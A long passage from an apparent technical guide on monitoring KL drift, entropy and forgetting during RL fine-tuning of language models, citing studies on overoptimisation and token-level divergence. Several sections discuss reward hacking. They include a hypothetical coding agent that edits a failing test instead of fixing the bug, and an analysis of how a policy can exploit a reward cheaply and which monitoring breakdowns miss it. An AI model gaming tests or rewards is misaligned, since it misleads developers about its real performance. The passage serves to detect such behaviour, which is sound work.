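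Distinguishing learning from failure requires other signals besides entropy. In one of Yu, Li and Wu's runs, accuracy fell to 0.2 per cent within 400 steps. Responses grew until they hit the length limit, and the share containing a final answer in the required format dropped from 95.2 to 1.0 per cent. Most updates around that time had no reward differences to learn from. The dashboard should therefore show entropy alongside response length, the share of properly finished answers and the share of prompts with no reward difference.

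Absolute entropy thresholds transfer poorly between projects. Xu and colleagues and Jin and colleagues both trained Qwen2.5-Math-7B on the same problems, but Xu's group reported a starting entropy of about 0.25 nats and Jin's reported 0.3657. The two groups used different limits on response length, and may also have averaged differently or used different prompt templates. An alarm set at 0.2 nats would go off after entropy fell by a fifth in Xu's project and by almost half in Jin's, so it is safer to set the threshold as a fraction of the run's starting entropy, measured on fixed prompts at temperature 1.

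## Finding where in the output the drift lies

Dashboards usually plot KL and entropy averaged over all sampled tokens. These averages can stay almost flat while the policy changes a decision that determines the rest of the response.

Suppose a coding agent writes a response of 1,000 tokens, and the policy and the reference model differ by 0.01 nats at every position. At one position, a single token decides whether the agent fixes a bug or edits the test that caught it. The reference model chooses to edit the test with a probability of 0.01, and further training raises the policy's probability to 0.9. The KL at that position becomes

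0.9 log(0.9/0.01) + 0.1 log(0.1/0.99) = 3.82 nats

If one decision adds 3.8 nats to a response's KL, the total rises from 10 to 13.8 nats, but the mean KL per token rises only from 0.010 to 0.014. A shift of 0.004 nats at every token would have the same effect on the mean. If only one response in ten reaches such a decision, the mean is 0.0104, a change too small to notice on a dashboard.

### Splitting KL into parts

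The KL per response is an expected sum over positions, so we can divide it exactly among any groups of positions that don't overlap and together cover the response. The monitoring job described earlier already computes what this requires, and only has to save more of it:

```text
for each response, at every position t that the policy wrote:
    kl[t]    = sum over v of exp(P[t,v]) * (P[t,v] - Q[t,v])
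    ratio[t] = P[t,y_t] - Q[t,y_t]
    save kl[t], ratio[t], t, length, prompt type, context

N = number of responses
for each group g of positions:
    log "contribution": (sum of kl over g) / N
    log "mean":         (sum of kl over g) / (positions in g)
    log "tail":         95th, 99th and 99.9th percentiles
                        and maximum of |ratio| over g
```

A group's contribution is its share of the total drift, while its mean shows how much the models disagree at a typical position. The two can rank groups differently, as in this made-up agent transcript:

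| Part of the response | Tokens | Mean KL (nats per token) | Contribution (nats) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before the first tool result | 700 | 0.008 | 5.6 |
| After a tool result | 250 | 0.020 | 5.0 |
| Final answer | 50 | 0.060 | 3.0 |
| Whole response | 1,000 | 0.0136 | 13.6 |

The text before the first tool result contributes the most to the total drift because there is so much of it, but drift per token is highest in the final answers.

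When measuring drift by token position, it helps to count from the start of the response to study openings and from the end to study answers. Relative position can group tokens that play different roles, since the first 1 per cent is two tokens of a 200-token response and forty of a 4,000-token one. When counting from the start, averages at late positions come only from long responses, which may be unusual in other ways.

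Prompt types can be as specific as the training set's labels allow, such as algebra, geometry and code repair. For each type, N should count only responses to prompts of that type. Context labels come from the transcript and can mark reasoning, code, final answers and text that follows a tool result.

Percentiles of the absolute log-ratio can expose a change without requiring anyone to guess the right group beforehand, provided the percentile is high enough. In 1,000 tokens, fifty lie above the 95th percentile, so the bug-fixing decision would not visibly affect that percentile. Even the 99.9th percentile can miss a token that matters in one response out of ten. A job should therefore also save the 200 or so positions with the highest KL, with the preceding text and each model's five most likely tokens, for somebody to read.

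A log-ratio can also be large in magnitude because training has made a token much less likely. For example, token B under the earlier policy (0.999, 0.001) has a log-ratio of −6.2. Keeping the sign distinguishes these cases from new behaviour. Sampler mismatch can also produce large gaps at single tokens, which is another reason to score both models in the same program.

Looking at many groups makes false alarms likely. With twenty groups and 95 per cent error bars, about one will appear to have changed even if none has, so a surprising result needs checking on new samples.

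### How concentrated the changes are

*Sparse but Critical* (Meng, Huang and colleagues, ICLR 2026) compared Qwen2.5-32B with two versions of it trained by RL on tasks with checkable answers. One used DAPO, without a KL penalty, and the other used SimpleRL, a more conservative recipe. Each trained model wrote 32 responses to every problem in AIME 2024 and AIME 2025, two mathematics competitions. The researchers then compared the trained model's next-token distribution with the original model's at every position in these responses.

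They used the Jensen–Shannon (JS) divergence, which measures how far each model is from M, the average of their two distributions:

JS = ½ KL(π_ref‖M) + ½ KL(π‖M)

Jensen-Shannon (JS) divergence is symmetric and never exceeds log 2, or 0.693 nats, so a few extreme positions can't dominate an average. It also stays finite when top-p sampling removes different tokens from the two distributions. However, it barely depends on how unlikely a newly favored token used to be. When a token's probability rises from 0.01 to 0.9, the JS divergence is 0.50 nats and the KL divergence is 3.8. When it rises from one in a million to 0.9, they are 0.53 and 12.1.

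The divergence was close to zero at more than 98 per cent of positions under SimpleRL and more than 83 per cent under DAPO, even though DAPO had no divergence penalty. SFT on the same base model changed predictions at many more positions, spread throughout the response.

On average, the changes were largest near the start of a response, smaller in the middle and slightly larger again at the end. Meng and colleagues link the early changes to the choice of approach and the late ones to formatting and stopping. Individual responses varied widely, though, and large changes could appear anywhere. "The" was among the most common tokens at changed positions, yet most occurrences of "the" had hardly changed, so a list of affected words is of little use without their context.

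Most changes promoted a token that was already plausible. At positions with a JS divergence above 0.1, the trained model's most likely token was among the original model's top three over 80 per cent of the time under DAPO and over 90 per cent under SimpleRL. Under DAPO, the trained model's most likely token had an original probability below 0.01 at only about 5 per cent of these positions. A jump from 0.01 to 0.9, as in the bug-fixing example, is therefore possible but unusual.

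The main measurements used distributions cut off at top-p 0.7, which could hide changes among unlikely tokens, but estimates of the full distributions showed a similar pattern. *Sparse but Critical* also follows a 7-billion-parameter model through DAPO training, scoring checkpoints on a fixed set of responses. The 95th and 99th percentiles of the divergence grew faster than lower percentiles, so a median would have missed much of the later change.

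### Swapping tokens between the models

To test whether these few positions matter, Meng and colleagues had one model write a response and let a second model choose some of the tokens. Before each token, they computed the JS divergence between the models. If it was above a threshold, set between 0.03 and 0.1, the second model chose the token, and otherwise the first model did. They also limited how many tokens the second model could choose, and varied this limit. Once it was reached, the first model finished the response alone.

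The table gives the number of interventions needed to reach roughly the other model's accuracy. It counts only those that actually changed the token.

| Training and test | RL tokens put into original model's response | Accuracy (%) | Original tokens put into RL model's response | Accuracy (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SimpleRL, AIME 2024 | 38 (3.9%) | 8.2 → over 25 | 29 (5.0%) | 25.5 → under 8.3 |
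| SimpleRL, AIME 2025 | 13 (1.5%) | 5.3 → over 14 | 31 (4.7%) | 12.7 → under 4 |
| DAPO, AIME 2024 | 280 (7.8%) | 8.2 → over 44 | 173 (10.1%) | 44.8 → under 8.5 |
| DAPO, AIME 2025 | 230 (6.5%) | 5.0 → over 33 | 181 (9.9%) | 32.0 → under 4.5 |

Accuracy changed gradually as the number of swaps increased, and even the first few had a measurable effect because all later text depends on them. Most of the substituted tokens looked reasonable, and many would seem interchangeable with the originals, so a person reading sample outputs could overlook the tokens that account for the gain.

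This is stronger evidence than a correlation, because the researchers changed the tokens and observed the result. Some effect is expected, since swapping at every changed position nearly turns one model into the other, but it takes surprisingly few tokens. A theorem in the paper's appendix gives only a loose guarantee. If the rule used a KL threshold ε, the KL between the mixed model and the model supplying the replacements would be at most ε times the expected number of tokens not replaced. With ε = 0.03 and 950 such tokens, the limit is 28.5 nats, which would allow the two models to have very different accuracy.

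The trained model has to be run at every position to find out where to intervene, so the experiment doesn't show that the original model needs only 38 hints to solve a problem by itself. It also doesn't establish which tokens developers should train on. Meng and colleagues raised average accuracy from 42.5 to 45.1 per cent by giving extra weight to tokens with a large update KL, but giving extra weight to tokens with a small update KL raised it to 44.9 per cent.

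### After tool calls

An agent's later tokens depend on search results, error messages and other text that neither the trained model nor the reference model wrote. These contexts may be unfamiliar to the reference model, so drift in them can differ from drift in ordinary text.

Microsoft's blog post *Diagnosing instability in production-scale agent reinforcement learning* (January 2026) describes a small experiment with a tool-using agent. The experiment tracked the 95th percentile of the absolute log-ratio per token, separately for text-only contexts and contexts after a tool result. The percentile stayed stable or fell in text-only contexts but grew steadily after tool results, with no corresponding spike in loss, reward or entropy. Restricting what the tools could return suppressed the growth.

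Microsoft argues that this growth makes updates noisier and eventually destabilises training, but the experiment only weakly supports this claim because the runs were small and short. Microsoft also calls the ratio an importance weight, which normally compares the policy with the older copy that generated the rollouts, but its formula divides by the reference policy. The growing tail could therefore reflect drift, large updates or stale rollouts, and a team repeating the measurement should log these separately. The result is still a good reason to split the data at tool calls, since the usual curves showed no sign of the problem.

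The overall mean can rise because the policy calls tools more often, even if the mean within each group stays the same, just as it can when the mix of prompts changes. In that case, the policy has changed at the tokens that start a tool call.

### True and false claims

Labels can also come from the meaning of the text. In *Features as Rewards*, Prasad, Watts and colleagues (2026) trained Gemma-3-12B-IT to make fewer false claims, using rewards from probes of its internal activations. The rewards applied to corrections and retractions that the model wrote in a separate context, so any drift in its ordinary answers was a side effect.

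The researchers had Gemini 2.5 Pro check each factual claim with web search, then averaged the KL per token separately over supported and unsupported claims. The penalty's reference model was replaced every 192 steps, but they measured drift from the original model.

| Text and direction of KL | Supported claims (nats per token) | Unsupported claims (nats per token) |
|---|---|---|
| Original model's text, reference-to-policy | 0.0127 | 0.0166 |
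| Trained model's text, policy-to-reference | 0.0151 | 0.0187 |

Drift was 31 per cent larger on unsupported claims in the original model's text and 24 per cent larger in the trained model's. In the main text, Prasad and colleagues give a range of 10 to 20 per cent and warn of large variation between random seeds. They take the gap as a sign that training mainly changed the claims it was meant to change.

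Another possible explanation is that uncertain predictions move more under any training, and a model is probably less certain when it invents a fact than when it recalls one. Comparing supported and unsupported tokens with the same starting entropy would help separate the two explanations.

The trained model made about 63 claims per response, of which about 16 were unsupported. If all claims were equally long, supported claims would account for about 71 per cent of the KL on claims, even though the mean was higher on unsupported ones.

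### Can a policy exploit a reward cheaply?

In the survey *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models*, Wang, Tian and colleagues (2026) argue that KL is a poor detector of reward hacking because a policy can exploit an unlikely feature, such as a sycophantic tone, while barely changing the overall KL. They give no measurement, but we can calculate the minimum KL this would require.

Suppose the reference model shows some behaviour in a fraction p of its responses and the policy shows it in a fraction q. The KL per response is then at least

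q log(q/p) + (1 − q) log[(1 − q)/(1 − p)]

The policy reaches this minimum if it changes only how often it uses the behaviour. For a policy that always uses it, the minimum is −log p. The last two columns assume 1,000-token responses and β = 0.05.

| Frequency under the reference model | Minimum KL per response (nats) | KL per token (nats) | Penalty on the reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in 2 | 0.69 | 0.0007 | 0.03 |
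| 1 in 10 | 2.30 | 0.0023 | 0.12 |
| 1 in 100 | 4.61 | 0.0046 | 0.23 |
| 1 in 1,000,000 | 13.8 | 0.0138 | 0.69 |

If the exploit raises the reward by 1, the gain exceeds the penalty for drift in every row. Wang and colleagues are therefore right that exploits can incur little penalty, but the penalty grows as the exploit becomes rarer under the reference model, and it is smallest for behaviors the reference model already produces often.

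An exploit adds more KL divergence if it requires many separate changes. Raising the probability of each of fifty independent word choices from 0.1 to 0.9 adds 88 nats. A sycophantic tone may add far less, because the policy only has to change the opening if the reference model, having just written "You're absolutely right", would probably continue in the same tone.

The optimum of the penalised objective leads to the same conclusion. *GARDO* (2025), a paper on image-generating models, points out that if the reference model assigns equal probability to a good output and a bad one, the proxy reward alone determines which is more likely at the optimum.

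Experiments with penalties are consistent with this but don't measure how far a policy must drift to exploit the reward. *Examining Reasoning LLMs-as-Judges in Non-Verifiable LLM Post-Training* (2026) trained Llama-3.1-8B against a judge model with penalty coefficients (β) from 0 to 0.1, and a stronger judge found similar reward hacking at every value. The exploit may have required little drift, or the policies may have drifted far because the reward outweighed the penalty.

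A penalty can also counteract a good change. In one setting in *Wrong the Same Way* (2026), training reduced hacking by itself. Raising β to 0.3 pulled the policy back towards the original model's mix of accepted answers, which cancelled the reduction and lowered accuracy from 97.8 to 82.1 per cent.

The best breakdown for detecting an exploit depends on what the policy does:

| Exploit | Where it shows | Where it is easy to miss |
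|---|---|---|
| Unlikely choice at one token | Maximum log-ratio, list of highest-KL positions | Mean per token, 95th percentile |
| Trick used on one type of prompt | KL by prompt type | Average over all prompts |
| Slight change of style at every token | Mean per token | Maximum log-ratio |
| Existing habit, now used every time | Count of the habit itself | All KL breakdowns |

The case in the last row is the hardest to detect. A choice whose probability goes from 0.5 to 1 has a log-ratio of 0.69, which wouldn't stand out among the changes that ordinary learning makes. To find it, someone has to suspect the habit and count how often it appears in responses from both models.

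A suspected exploit can be tested by swapping tokens: the reference model chooses the tokens at the suspicious positions, the policy finishes the response, and the result is scored again. If the proxy reward falls but a better measure of quality doesn't, the policy's original tokens were probably raising the reward without improving the answer.

### Distance between weights

Comparing the weights of two checkpoints takes little computation and no prompts. *Sparse but Critical* divides the sum of the absolute weight changes by the sum of the absolute values of the old and new weights. With the same amount of data and number of steps, this ratio for Qwen2.5-32B was 0.00143 after RL and 0.00347 after SFT. For Qwen2.5-Math-7B, it was 0.00136 after RL and 0.00944 after SFT.

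Weight distance can confirm that training changed a model and show which layers changed, but it can't replace KL because it doesn't measure how much the outputs changed. Reordering a layer's hidden units, along with their connections, changes many weights but leaves the outputs the same, while a small weight change in a sensitive place can alter many responses.

Rottman, Tonin and colleagues (2026), in *Connecting Low-Rank Adapters and Policy Stability in GRPO Fine-Tuning*, derive a link between the two for LoRA. This method freezes the original weight matrix and adds the product BA of two thin trainable matrices, whose shared inner dimension is the rank r. Apart from terms that become negligible at small learning rates, their bound is

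KL ≤ μ exp(μ), with μ = √(rk) ( ‖B₀‖ ‖ΔA‖ + ‖A₀‖ ‖ΔB‖ )

Here k is the number of inputs, A₀ and B₀ are the starting matrices, and ΔA and ΔB are their changes. For changes of a given size, quadrupling the rank doubles μ. The bound is 0.11 nats at μ = 0.1 but 742 nats at μ = 5, so it becomes useless once a policy has moved far. It also covers only a single layer trained on yes-or-no classification, and Rottman and colleagues offer it as intuition for language models, not as a numerical limit.

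Their experiments agree with the general direction, with KL growing with rank in 300-step runs on three models of 1 to 3 billion parameters. Ranks of 64 or more gave about ten times the KL of ranks up to 16. On the 1-billion-parameter model, rank 16 kept KL about ten times lower than full fine-tuning, with or without a penalty. Each setting was run with only one random seed, and all settings used the same learning rate, so smaller effective steps at low rank could explain part of the difference. A low rank is therefore a reason to expect less drift, but measuring the drift requires comparing the models' outputs.

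## What a KL value predicts, and how to set limits

Developers track KL mainly as an early warning of overoptimisation, in which proxy reward keeps rising while gold reward falls, and of the loss of earlier abilities. KL predicts both problems in some experiments, but the value at which they start varies widely between projects.

### The overoptimisation curve

In *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022) measured how gold reward changes as a policy moves away from its starting model. They used a reward model with 6 billion parameters, the gold model, in place of human labellers because collecting enough human judgements would have cost too much. They trained proxy reward models with 3 million to 3 billion parameters on the gold model's labels for 100,000 pairs of responses. They then optimised policies against each proxy and scored the results with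 the gold model.

They compared RL with best-of-n sampling, which draws n responses from the starting model and keeps the one with the highest proxy score. With both methods, the gold score rose, reached a peak and then fell. Writing d for the square root of the policy-to-reference KL, they fitted the gain in gold score with

best-of-n: R(d) = d(α − βd)

RL: R(d) = d(α − β log d)

Here α and β are fitted constants, and this β is unrelated to the penalty coefficient. α describes how fast the gold score rises at first, and β describes how fast the gain wears off. The researchers chose the best-of-n formula using data up to n = 1,000, and it then accurately predicted the results up to n = 60,000. The RL formula has an infinite slope at d = 0, so it probably fails very close to the starting model.

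The peak of the RL curve lies where its slope is zero:

α − β log d − β = 0, so d = exp(α/β − 1)

With α = 1 and β = 0.3, d is 10.3 and the KL at the peak is d², or about 106 nats. The gold gain there is βd, or 3.1. Small changes in β move the peak a long way:

| β (with α = 1) | KL at the peak (nats) | Gold gain at the peak |
|---|---|---|
| 0.25 | 403 | 5.0 |
| 0.30 | 106 | 3.1 |
| 0.35 | 41 | 2.2 |

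The curve is flat near its peak, though. Under the RL formula, for any α and β, a policy that stops at half the peak's KL still gets 95 per cent of the maximum gain. It gets 92 per cent at twice the peak's KL, but only 61 per cent at four times. A team that is unsure where the peak lies therefore gives up little of the gain by stopping early.

Random errors in the proxy can't explain the fall in the gold score. Suppose the proxy score equals the gold score plus independent noise, both normally distributed, and the noise has half the variance of the gold score. Selecting responses whose proxy score is 3 points higher then raises the gold score by 2 points on average, so the policy still improves, but by less than the proxy indicates. Gao and colleagues attribute most of the decline to the reward model's errors on text unlike its training data. If longer answers were always better in that data,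 for example, the reward model may keep rewarding length after extra length stops helping.

β fell smoothly as the proxy reward model grew, so policies could move further before their gold score declined. Policy size mattered much less. Policies with 1.2 and 6 billion parameters reached their peak gold scores at almost the same KL, although the larger one improved less.

#### The effect of a KL penalty

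Gao and colleagues ran most of their experiments without a KL penalty. Adding one raised the proxy score at a given KL but left the gold score at that KL unchanged. The penalty made the gold score level off earlier, much like stopping the run early. They warn that this result may be sensitive to the training settings. If it holds, two runs with different penalty coefficients but the same KL should have similar gold scores, so the measured KL is a better guide to the gold score than the coefficient is. *Theoretical Limits of Language Model Alignment* (2026) links smaller penalties with more reward hacking.

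#### The same curve without a reward model

Rafailov, Chittepu and colleagues found a similar hump in methods such as DPO, which train the policy directly on pairs of preferred and rejected responses (*Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms*, 2024). They trained models with 1, 2.8 and 6.9 billion parameters to summarise Reddit posts, using three training objectives and seven penalty strengths. GPT-4 then compared the models' summaries with those in the dataset. With weak penalties, the win rate often peaked a quarter of the way through the first pass over the data, then fell as KL continued to rise.

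The RL formula fitted these win rates with half the error of a quadratic curve in KL, but a quadratic curve in d fitted them about as well as the formula did. The evidence that win rates rise and then fall is therefore stronger than the evidence for the exact formula.

Model size mattered more here than in Gao's result. The smallest model reached much higher KL values and overoptimised almost at once. The results may differ because the policy in these methods also serves as the reward model, so a smaller policy means a weaker reward model.

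### Why KL cannot compare methods

Best-of-n sampling reaches a given gold score at a much lower KL than RL does. Its KL follows from n alone. Rank all of the starting model's possible responses by proxy score on a scale from 0 to 1, so that a random response has a rank u spread evenly over the scale. The best of n has density nuⁿ⁻¹, which makes its log-ratio log n + (n − 1) log u. For the best of n, log u averages −1/n, so

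KL = log n − (n − 1)/n

| n | KL (nats) |
|---|---|
| 4 | 0.64 |
| 16 | 1.84 |
| 1,000 | 5.91 |
| 60,000 | 10.00 |

The formula assumes that no two responses tie. For example, if the starting model always writes the same response, best-of-n changes nothing and the true KL is zero.

Even choosing the best of 60,000 responses gives a KL of only 10 nats, because this method just selects from the starting model's own responses. RL changes the weights at every step, and without a KL penalty its KL grew roughly with the square of the number of steps. Gao and colleagues therefore warn against using KL to compare how strongly different methods have optimised a policy. Some changes add KL without affecting reward, and a small, well-aimed change can alter behaviour a great deal while adding very little KL. As the previous section showed, many small changes of wording can add far more KL than one trick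 that raises reward.

The two methods looked more alike on a plot of gold score against proxy score than on a plot of gold score against KL, though RL reached a higher peak gold score. A comparison of algorithms should therefore include both scores as well as KL.

We can also estimate how much KL a run needed to reach its reward. The optimum from the first section, π_ref exp(r/β)/Z, gives the highest reward available at each KL. Ziegler and colleagues estimated this maximum by sampling many continuations from the starting model and reweighting them by exp(r/β). If a policy has far more KL than the estimated minimum for its reward, much of its drift didn't contribute to the reward. The method works only for small drift, because reweighting N samples cannot represent a KL above log N, which is 9 nats for 8,192 samples per prompt.

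### Preference data and the KL budget

A reward model trained on more comparisons should withstand more optimisation. Gao and colleagues found that this generally holds, but they did not find a clean formula for it. With fewer than about 2,000 comparisons, their reward models barely beat chance. *Revisiting Scaling Laws for Reward Optimization* (Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias, 2026) proposes a formula in which the achievable gain grows roughly as the square root of log M or K, whichever is smaller, where M is the number of comparisons and K is the KL budget.

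Their argument treats gold rewards as independent draws from a normal distribution with standard deviation σ. The best of N such draws exceeds the mean by at most σ√(2 log N). M comparisons cover at most 2M responses, of which a fraction p are suitable answers to any given prompt, so the data can help choose among only about 2pM candidates. The KL budget sets a separate limit of σ√(2K). Together these give

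gain ≤ σ √( 2 min{ K, log(1 + 2pM) } )

Once K exceeds log(1 + 2pM), more drift cannot raise this limit, and in practice it risks overoptimisation. With p = 0.01, the formula gives:

| Comparisons | KL beyond which the limit stops rising (nats) | Largest possible gain |
|---|---|---|
| 10,000 | 5.3 | 3.3σ |
| 100,000 | 7.6 | 3.9σ |
| 1,000,000 | 9.9 | 4.4σ |

Ten times as much data justifies only about 2.3 more nats.

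To test the formula, Aouad and colleagues used a gold model with 70 billion parameters and proxies with 0.6, 1.7 and 4 billion. They trained the proxies on 600 to 300,000 comparisons and recorded the highest gold score that best-of-n sampling reached with each. For the smallest proxy, √(log M) explained 99.2 per cent of the variance in these peak scores, compared with 80.3 per cent for √M and 57.1 per cent for M. A curve in log M explained 99.0 per cent, so it's unclear whether the formula needs the square root for that proxy. For the two larger proxies, the square-root form fitted significantly better when the labels had no noise.

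They didn't train any policies. They tested only best-of-n, up to n = 8,192 (about 8 nats), and a reweighting of saved samples. The fits also concern the height of the peak, so the rule for choosing K rests mainly on the theory. RL uses KL much less efficiently, so the values in the table would be too strict as limits for an RL run. Nobody knows p for a real dataset, either. The formula is better used as a reason to recalibrate a limit after collecting much more data, and to expect the limit to rise only modestly.

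### Does KL predict forgetting?

A policy can keep improving on its task while losing abilities that the reward doesn't measure. The strongest evidence that KL predicts this loss comes from Shenfeld and colleagues, who found that forgetting correlated closely with KL measured on the new task in a toy setting, and less closely in language models.

In the toy setting, the network first learned to classify pictures of clothing as well as handwritten digits. The researchers then trained it further on the odd-or-even digit task alone and measured how much worse it became at clothing. They repeated this about 500 times for each training method and compared several predictors of forgetting:

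| Predictor | Variance in forgetting explained |
|---|---|
| Reference-to-policy KL | 96% |
| Policy-to-reference KL | 93% |
| Total variation distance between outputs | 80% |
| Change in weights (three measures) | 34–58% |
| Change in internal activations (two measures) | 52–55% |

The policy-to-reference KL, which most dashboards log, was almost as predictive as the reference-to-policy KL. A project that has only the former still has a usable signal, at least in this setting.

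A further test varied the drift while keeping the task the same. Suppose the starting network, shown a 4, gives the digit 4 a probability of 0.5, 8 a probability of 0.2, 0 a probability of 0.1, and odd digits the remaining 0.2. Fine-tuning it to answer 0 for every even digit makes it perfectly accurate, with a policy-to-reference KL of log(1/0.1), or 2.30 nats. Fine-tuning it to keep the three even answers in their original proportions makes it just as accurate, with a KL of only log(1/0.8), or 0.22 nats. When Shenfeld and colleagues used SFT with labels chosen the second way, the network forgot even less than it did under RL. SFT on the outputs of an RL-trained network matched RL's results. Both findings suggest that the distribution a model learns matters more than the training algorithm.

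#### Weaker results in other experiments

The weaker correlation of 0.52 in *Retaining by Doing* comes from experiments that trained two small models on instruction following (IFEval), general knowledge (MMLU) or an arithmetic puzzle (Countdown), using RL or two kinds of SFT. These are five of the eighteen results:

| Model and training task | Method | Reference-to-policy KL | Average drop on other tasks (points) |
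|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen, MMLU | SFT on its own correct answers | 3.0 | 14.0 |
| Qwen, MMLU | SFT on a larger model's answers | 9.2 | 11.9 |
| Qwen, Countdown | RL | 34.9 | 0.9 |
| Llama, IFEval | SFT on a larger model's answers | 61.1 | 26.2 |
| Llama, Countdown | RL | 70.6 | −0.6 |

The third model drifted almost twelve times as far as the first but forgot far less.

Much of the disagreement with Shenfeld's result comes from mixing tasks. KL reached 1,255 on Countdown but never exceeded 61 on the other two tasks. Calculated separately for each training task from the published values, the correlation between KL and forgetting is 0.75 for IFEval and 0.90 for both MMLU and Countdown. Each correlation is based on only six models and partly reflects the fact that RL produced both less drift and less forgetting than SFT. Among the four SFT models trained on Countdown, higher KL did not go with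 more forgetting.

Noise may also have weakened the correlation, since each KL estimate used only 100 examples. Shenfeld and colleagues trained many versions of one language model under different settings, which makes a regular curve easier to see.

*Updating Parametric Knowledge with Context Distillation Retains Post-Training Capabilities* (Padmanabhan, Gul and Goyal, 2026) found no consistent relation between KL and lost ability in models trained on new documents. Across two models and two sets of documents, the correlation between KL and lost instruction-following ability ranged from −0.55 to 0.51, and for mathematics from −0.40 to 0.54. With six versions in each comparison, none of these correlations differs reliably from zero. The training was also supervised, so the results may not apply to RL.

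Their experiments do show which abilities to test first. After ordinary fine-tuning on synthetic news articles, Qwen-2.5-7B-Instruct fell from 80.7 to 65.8 per cent on instruction following and from 49.9 to 24.5 per cent on hard mathematics, but barely changed on several tests of knowledge and reasoning. In general, fine-tuning did the most damage to the skills that had improved most between the pretrained model and the released one.

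#### What else affects forgetting

KL on the new task measures how far the model has drifted from its reference on that task's prompts. It can predict worse performance on other tasks only because the model uses the same weights for all prompts, and how much one task's updates disturb another depends on the model. Shenfeld and colleagues acknowledge that they can't explain the mechanism, and that the relation between KL and forgetting might differ in the largest models.

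*Mechanistic origins of catastrophic forgetting* (2026) looks for the mechanism of forgetting in circuits, groups of internal components that together carry out a task. When Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct learned to answer science questions, RL preserved more of the original circuits than SFT did, but the model learned more slowly. *Simple Recipe Works* (2026) found that preventing forgetting in models that control robots required a large pretrained model and LoRA, the low-rank method from the previous section, as well as RL on the model's own attempts.

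KL on the training task is therefore useful for comparing checkpoints of one recipe, but not for comparing different tasks or training methods. Drift on ordinary requests, measured with the third prompt set described earlier, is a more direct sign of changes outside the training task. Neither measurement replaces benchmarks, but benchmarks take more compute, so it is sensible to measure KL at every checkpoint and run benchmarks at fixed intervals and whenever KL rises unexpectedly.

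### Setting a limit

The best basis for a KL limit is a calibration run. The team trains without a KL penalty until quality clearly falls, saving checkpoints as it goes. It then scores each checkpoint with a better measure than the training reward, such as human ratings or a stronger reward model. When a program checks the answers, forgetting may be the greater danger, so the scores should also cover instruction following and other skills outside the training task.

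Quality is better plotted against KL than against training steps, because runs with the same settings can drift at different speeds. Suppose the gold scores follow the earlier curve with α = 1 and β = 0.3, and have a measurement error of about 0.1. Every checkpoint between roughly 60 and 170 nats is then within 0.1 of the peak score, so the measurements are too noisy to locate the peak precisely. A limit of 60 nats gives almost the same quality with much less drift.

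*Robust Policy Optimization to Prevent Catastrophic Forgetting* (2026) chose a KL limit in a similar way, though for ordinary fine-tuning. The researchers fine-tuned models on school mathematics problems with settings that ranged from gentle to aggressive, then plotted safety and helpfulness against KL. Helpfulness consistently dropped at around 0.3 nats per token, so they used that value as their limit.

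The gold scores can also be misleading. In Ziegler and colleagues' summarisation experiments, labellers preferred the trained policy's summaries to human-written ones 96 per cent of the time on one dataset and 84 per cent on the other. But the policy had mostly learned to copy whole sentences from the source. The researchers suspect that some labellers used copied text as a quick sign that a summary was accurate, so someone should read samples from the calibration run before trusting its scores.

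#### Using earlier runs

A team that has trained with the same recipe several times can compare a new run with the successful ones. If five good runs had KL values of 18, 20, 21, 23 and 28 nats at step 500, the team should investigate a new run at 45 nats but not one at 29. A sixth good run has a one-in-six chance of exceeding the other five at any given step, so an alarm set at the highest earlier value would go off far too often.

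It helps to compare a new run's KL with that of past runs at equal reward as well as at equal steps, because a run that learns faster usually drifts faster too. The main weakness of this method is that the past runs may not have been healthy. If all of them exploited the same flaw in the reward, a new run that does the same will look normal.

#### Watching for sudden changes

When there are no earlier runs to compare with, a run can only be judged against its own past. Without a penalty, KL tends to grow with the square of the number of steps, so its square root is easier to judge by eye. For example, KL values of 4, 9, 16 and 25 nats at evenly spaced checkpoints have square roots of 2, 3, 4 and 5, which is a steady trend even though the raw values seem to accelerate. The next value would be 36 if the trend continued, so 64 would be a clear departure from it.

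This method can catch instability, such as the spike that Ma and colleagues saw when reward collapsed, but not ordinary overoptimisation. In Gao's experiments, KL rose steadily throughout RL training, so the KL curve doesn't show when the gold score starts to fall.

| Basis for the limit | Can detect | Can miss | What it requires |
|---|---|---|---|
| Calibration run | Gradual loss of quality | Faults that the gold score shares | An extra run and many gold scores |
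| Earlier runs | Departures from normal drift | Faults common to all the runs | Several runs of the same recipe |
| The run's own past | Sudden instability | Slow overoptimisation | Regular KL measurements |

A team can combine a calibrated limit on the KL with a second alarm for sudden changes. Before acting on either, the team should confirm that the change is larger than the error bar and didn't come from a new mix of prompts, longer responses or a reset of the reference model.

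### Why no threshold is universal

The limit of 0.3 nats per token would have ruled out one of the earliest successes, Ziegler and colleagues' positive-sentiment policy. That policy reached 0.42 nats per token, and labellers preferred its continuations to the starting model's 88 per cent of the time. But the limit also allows 300 nats over a response of 1,000 tokens, so an alarm based only on the average could miss dozens of changes like the bug-fixing decision in the previous section.

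Tasks also differ in how much drift they require. By the calculation in the first section, a perfect score requires a KL of at least 0.1 nats on a problem the reference model solves 90 per cent of the time, and at least 4.6 nats on one it solves 1 per cent of the time. A limit of 2 nats would be far more than the easy problem requires, but it would prevent the model from learning to solve the hard one every time.

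A reward model also stays useful at a higher KL if it is larger or was trained on more comparisons. Training against a correct checker may show no overoptimisation peak. The same policy can have quite different KL values depending on the reference model, the prompts and the direction of the divergence. A limit from another project is therefore useful only if most of these details match, and anyone publishing a limit should include them.

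### Responding to an alarm

The first response is to read samples. Fresh responses to the fixed prompts, next to the reference model's responses to the same prompts, often show whether the model has learned a better method, a trick or a harmless habit. The positions with the highest KL are a good place to start. The team should also score the checkpoint with the gold measure and run the tests of other abilities. The right action depends on the results:

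| Finding | Response |
|---|---|
| Gold score rising, samples sound, other abilities intact | Continue, and record why the limit was too low |
| Gold score flat while KL rises | Stop and keep an earlier checkpoint |
| Gold score falling while proxy reward rises | Roll back and repair the reward |
| Sudden jump in KL with falling reward | Roll back, then check sampler mismatch and the learning rate |
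| Gold score rising but other abilities falling | Roll back, then change the data or restrain the policy more |

Rolling back means restoring an earlier checkpoint together with its optimiser state. The best checkpoint to restore is the one with the best gold score and test results, which may date from well before the alarm. Resuming with the same settings will probably lead to the same problem, so the team also has to change something.

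If the reward is the problem, collecting new labels on the policy's current responses can help. Ziegler and colleagues retrained their reward model on such labels 19 times during a run. On Reddit summaries, labellers preferred the resulting policy to one trained with a fixed reward model 71 per cent of the time, but retraining made little difference on the simpler style tasks.

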